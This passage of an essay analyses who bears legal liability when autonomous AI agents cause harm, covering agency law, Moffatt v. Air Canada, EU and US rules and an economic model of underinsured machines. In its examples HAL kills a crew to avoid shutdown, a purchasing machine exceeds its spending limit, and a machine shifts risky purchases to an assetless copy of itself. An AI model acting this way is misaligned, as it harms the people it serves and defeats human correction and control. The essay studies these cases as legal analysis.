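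According to the same paper, providers often use their terms of service to cap damages and send disputes to arbitration, although it would be simplest for the firm to take full responsibility for its machines. Treating the machine as the firm's subagent does not help either, because a human subagent would be personally liable to the author, whereas a machine has no assets or freedom to lose. Complete loyalty to the user would not even be desirable, because the machine would then carry out illegal orders.

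The law allows several principals to share an agent. Kolt notes that they can settle conflicts of interest by all giving informed consent, but this is unworkable for a system that serves millions of people. After an accident, each company involved can also blame the others. Kolt suggests asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. In the student's case, the developer has the test results and can change the model, the vendor can restrict which sellers the machine may use, and the institute can inspect the centrifuge when it arrives.

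Responsibility is harder to assign when one machine delegates to another. Choosing an unsuitable purchasing machine could be negligent selection by the institute, but if its machine picked an unreliable helper, Gabison and Xian think a court would be more likely to find negligent supervision. They also warn that holding only the coordinating machine's provider liable would give the makers of the helpers no reason to improve them.

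The hardest case is a machine that disobeys. Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, gives the example of HAL, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL kills most of the crew after learning that they may shut it down. An agent who defies the principal's instructions and goes off on a "frolic and detour" traditionally stops being an agent for that purpose. Vladeck suggests that HAL had arguably become no one's agent before it turned on the crew.

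Applied strictly, this rule would release the principal in the cases where a machine does the most damage. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who argues that if principals are liable only for agents they control, an operator can escape liability by failing to control its machine.

HAL also had not lost its mandate in the sense used here, because the surviving astronaut could still shut it down, and did. Exceeding a mandate is different from having none, and facts about the machine alone don't determine whether its principal should pay for the excess. The law already makes principals pay in some cases. A principal who supervised badly may be liable for negligence. If the purchasing machine agrees to pay $45,000 despite its $40,000 limit, the contract may still bind the institute when the institute's own conduct gave the supplier good reason to think the machine had the authority to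 spend that much.

### What courts and legislatures have decided

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its website chatbot. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death, and the chatbot told him that he could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare after buying the ticket. The airline refused him the refund because its policy did not allow this. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for the chatbot as part of its website, and ordered it to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

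The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The chatbot had also only given out information, which is quite different from spending $40,000. But the reasoning seems to apply to spending too, because a company that uses a machine to deal with the public has at least as much reason to answer for what the machine buys as for what it tells people.

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system did not cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it, so the difficulty with foreseeability remains.

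The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products put on the market after that date. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. A court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the defect or link is likely. The court can also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale when judging whether it is defective.

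The directive would help the student more than the institute. It covers injury to people, some damage to private property and the loss of personal data, so the institute could not use it to recover money wasted on an unsuitable centrifuge. If several companies are liable, the student can claim the full amount from any of them, and a company cannot avoid liability by contract. Manufacturers can still defend themselves by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, a defence that resembles the responsibility gap. Member states may exclude this defence under certain conditions. In 2022 the European Commission proposed separate rules on fault-based claims involving AI, but it abandoned them in 2025.

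None of these rules treats the machine as the defendant. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 ruled that out by passing laws that deny AI systems legal personhood, the kind of legal standing that companies have. Wyoming allows software to manage a certain kind of limited liability company, though only the company is a legal person. *Agents Aren't Agents* mentions Wyoming's rule as a hint that AI personhood may come eventually.

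### A machine that answers for itself

Under the equal-autonomy model, nobody has authority over the machine, so there is no principal to hold liable for what it does. If the machine can own property and make contracts, as Salib and Goldstein propose, it is the obvious defendant.

A machine that chooses its own ends has a kind of control over its conduct that the care-home robot lacks, but it may still not deserve blame. It could choose to spend all its time looking for prime numbers and have no idea why it matters if a student gets hurt. Porter argues that a future machine could bear a small share of moral responsibility if it learned to act out of genuine concern for others. Autonomy over ends does not guarantee such concern, so an equally autonomous machine could still leave a responsibility gap.

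Deterrence requires less of a machine than blame does, since the machine only has to care about the penalty. But Kolt warns that designers who tried to make machines value money or freedom could make matters worse. A purchasing machine that wanted money for itself would have a conflict of interest with the institute of the kind agency law tries to prevent, and one that valued its freedom might resist being switched off.

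These are good reasons not to give the institute's machine such motives, but they apply less strongly to a machine that already has goals of its own. If it needs computing power to look for primes, a fine that leaves it less money for computing power gives it a reason to be careful, provided that its behaviour responds to incentives. Companies have no feelings either, and fines still influence them, though partly through the people who run them.

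The machine also has to be able to pay. Suppose the student's injury amounts to a harm of 100, and that without precautions the chance of it is 0.20. Having an engineer inspect every used rotor would cost 8 and reduce the chance to 0.05. The expected harm would fall from 20 to 5, so the inspection is worth having. Whether anyone pays for it depends on how much they stand to lose:

| | Owner liable for the full 100 | Machine with assets of 40 |
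|---|---|---|
| Expected payment without the precaution | 20 | 8 |
| Expected payment with it | 5 | 2 |
| Saving | 15 | 6 |
| Cost of the precaution | 8 | 8 |
| Takes the precaution? | Yes | No |

The machine may care about money as much as the owner does, but it cannot lose more than it has. It therefore ignores the other 60 of the harm, and if the rotor breaks, the student is not compensated for that 60. Economists call such a defendant "judgment-proof". The machine may also take risks that it should not take at all. If the purchase earns it 10, it will go ahead because it expects to pay only 8, even though the total expected cost is 13 with the inspection included.

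This also gives owners a reason to want legal personhood for their machines. A company with 1,000 in the bank will pay for the inspection if it is liable. If the law lets the company make the machine a separate legal person with assets of 40 and escape liability itself, nobody will pay for the inspection, and the chance of injury in this example rises from 0.05 to 0.20.

One remedy is insurance. An insurer that covers the full 100 and breaks even would charge 20 for a machine that skips the inspection and 5 for one that has it done. The inspection then costs 8 and saves 15 in premiums, so the machine pays for it. This works only if the insurer can verify the inspection. Otherwise it will charge 20 either way, and the machine will gain nothing by taking care, which is moral hazard again. The insurance would also have to be compulsory, because insurance and the inspection together cost the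 machine 13, and it expects to lose only 8 if it has neither.

The law could instead require the machine to hold a minimum amount of assets. Inspection is worthwhile for the machine if 0.15 times its assets exceeds 8, so anything above about 53 would make it careful. That minimum would not fully compensate the student, who needs 100. The money would also have to be kept out of the machine's reach, perhaps in a deposit. Otherwise the machine could spend it beforehand, or hand the risky purchases to a copy of itself with almost nothing in its account.

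Both remedies would help with the machine that keeps ordering equipment after its institute has closed. Kolt quotes the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who compares abandoned AI agents to space junk, satellites that people launch and then forget. A deposit paid before the machine starts work would remain after its owner had gone. An insurance policy would last only as long as someone paid the premiums, so the machine's permission to operate would have to end when the policy did.

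A third possibility is to make other parties liable for what the machine cannot pay. Suppose the company that hosts the machine has to cover the remaining 60. The inspection cuts the host's expected payment from 12 to 3, a saving of 9, so the host would pay the inspection's full cost of 8 even if the machine contributed nothing. If the host and the developer each had to cover 30, each would save only 4.5, and neither would pay for the inspection alone. They could split the cost, but they would have to agree on it first.

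According to Gabison and Xian, courts that cannot work out who caused what tend to hold each party liable for the full harm, a rule called joint and several liability. This protects the student if one company goes bankrupt. It does not settle who should pay for the inspection, because each company may still expect to bear only half the cost in the end.

A host that shares liability for the machine's mistakes will want to inspect its purchases, restrict its suppliers and suspend it when something looks wrong. If the machine can switch hosts, it has agreed to these terms, and the equal-autonomy model still applies. But if every host insists on these terms and the machine cannot run without a host, its agreement means little, and the host has much of the control that a principal would have.
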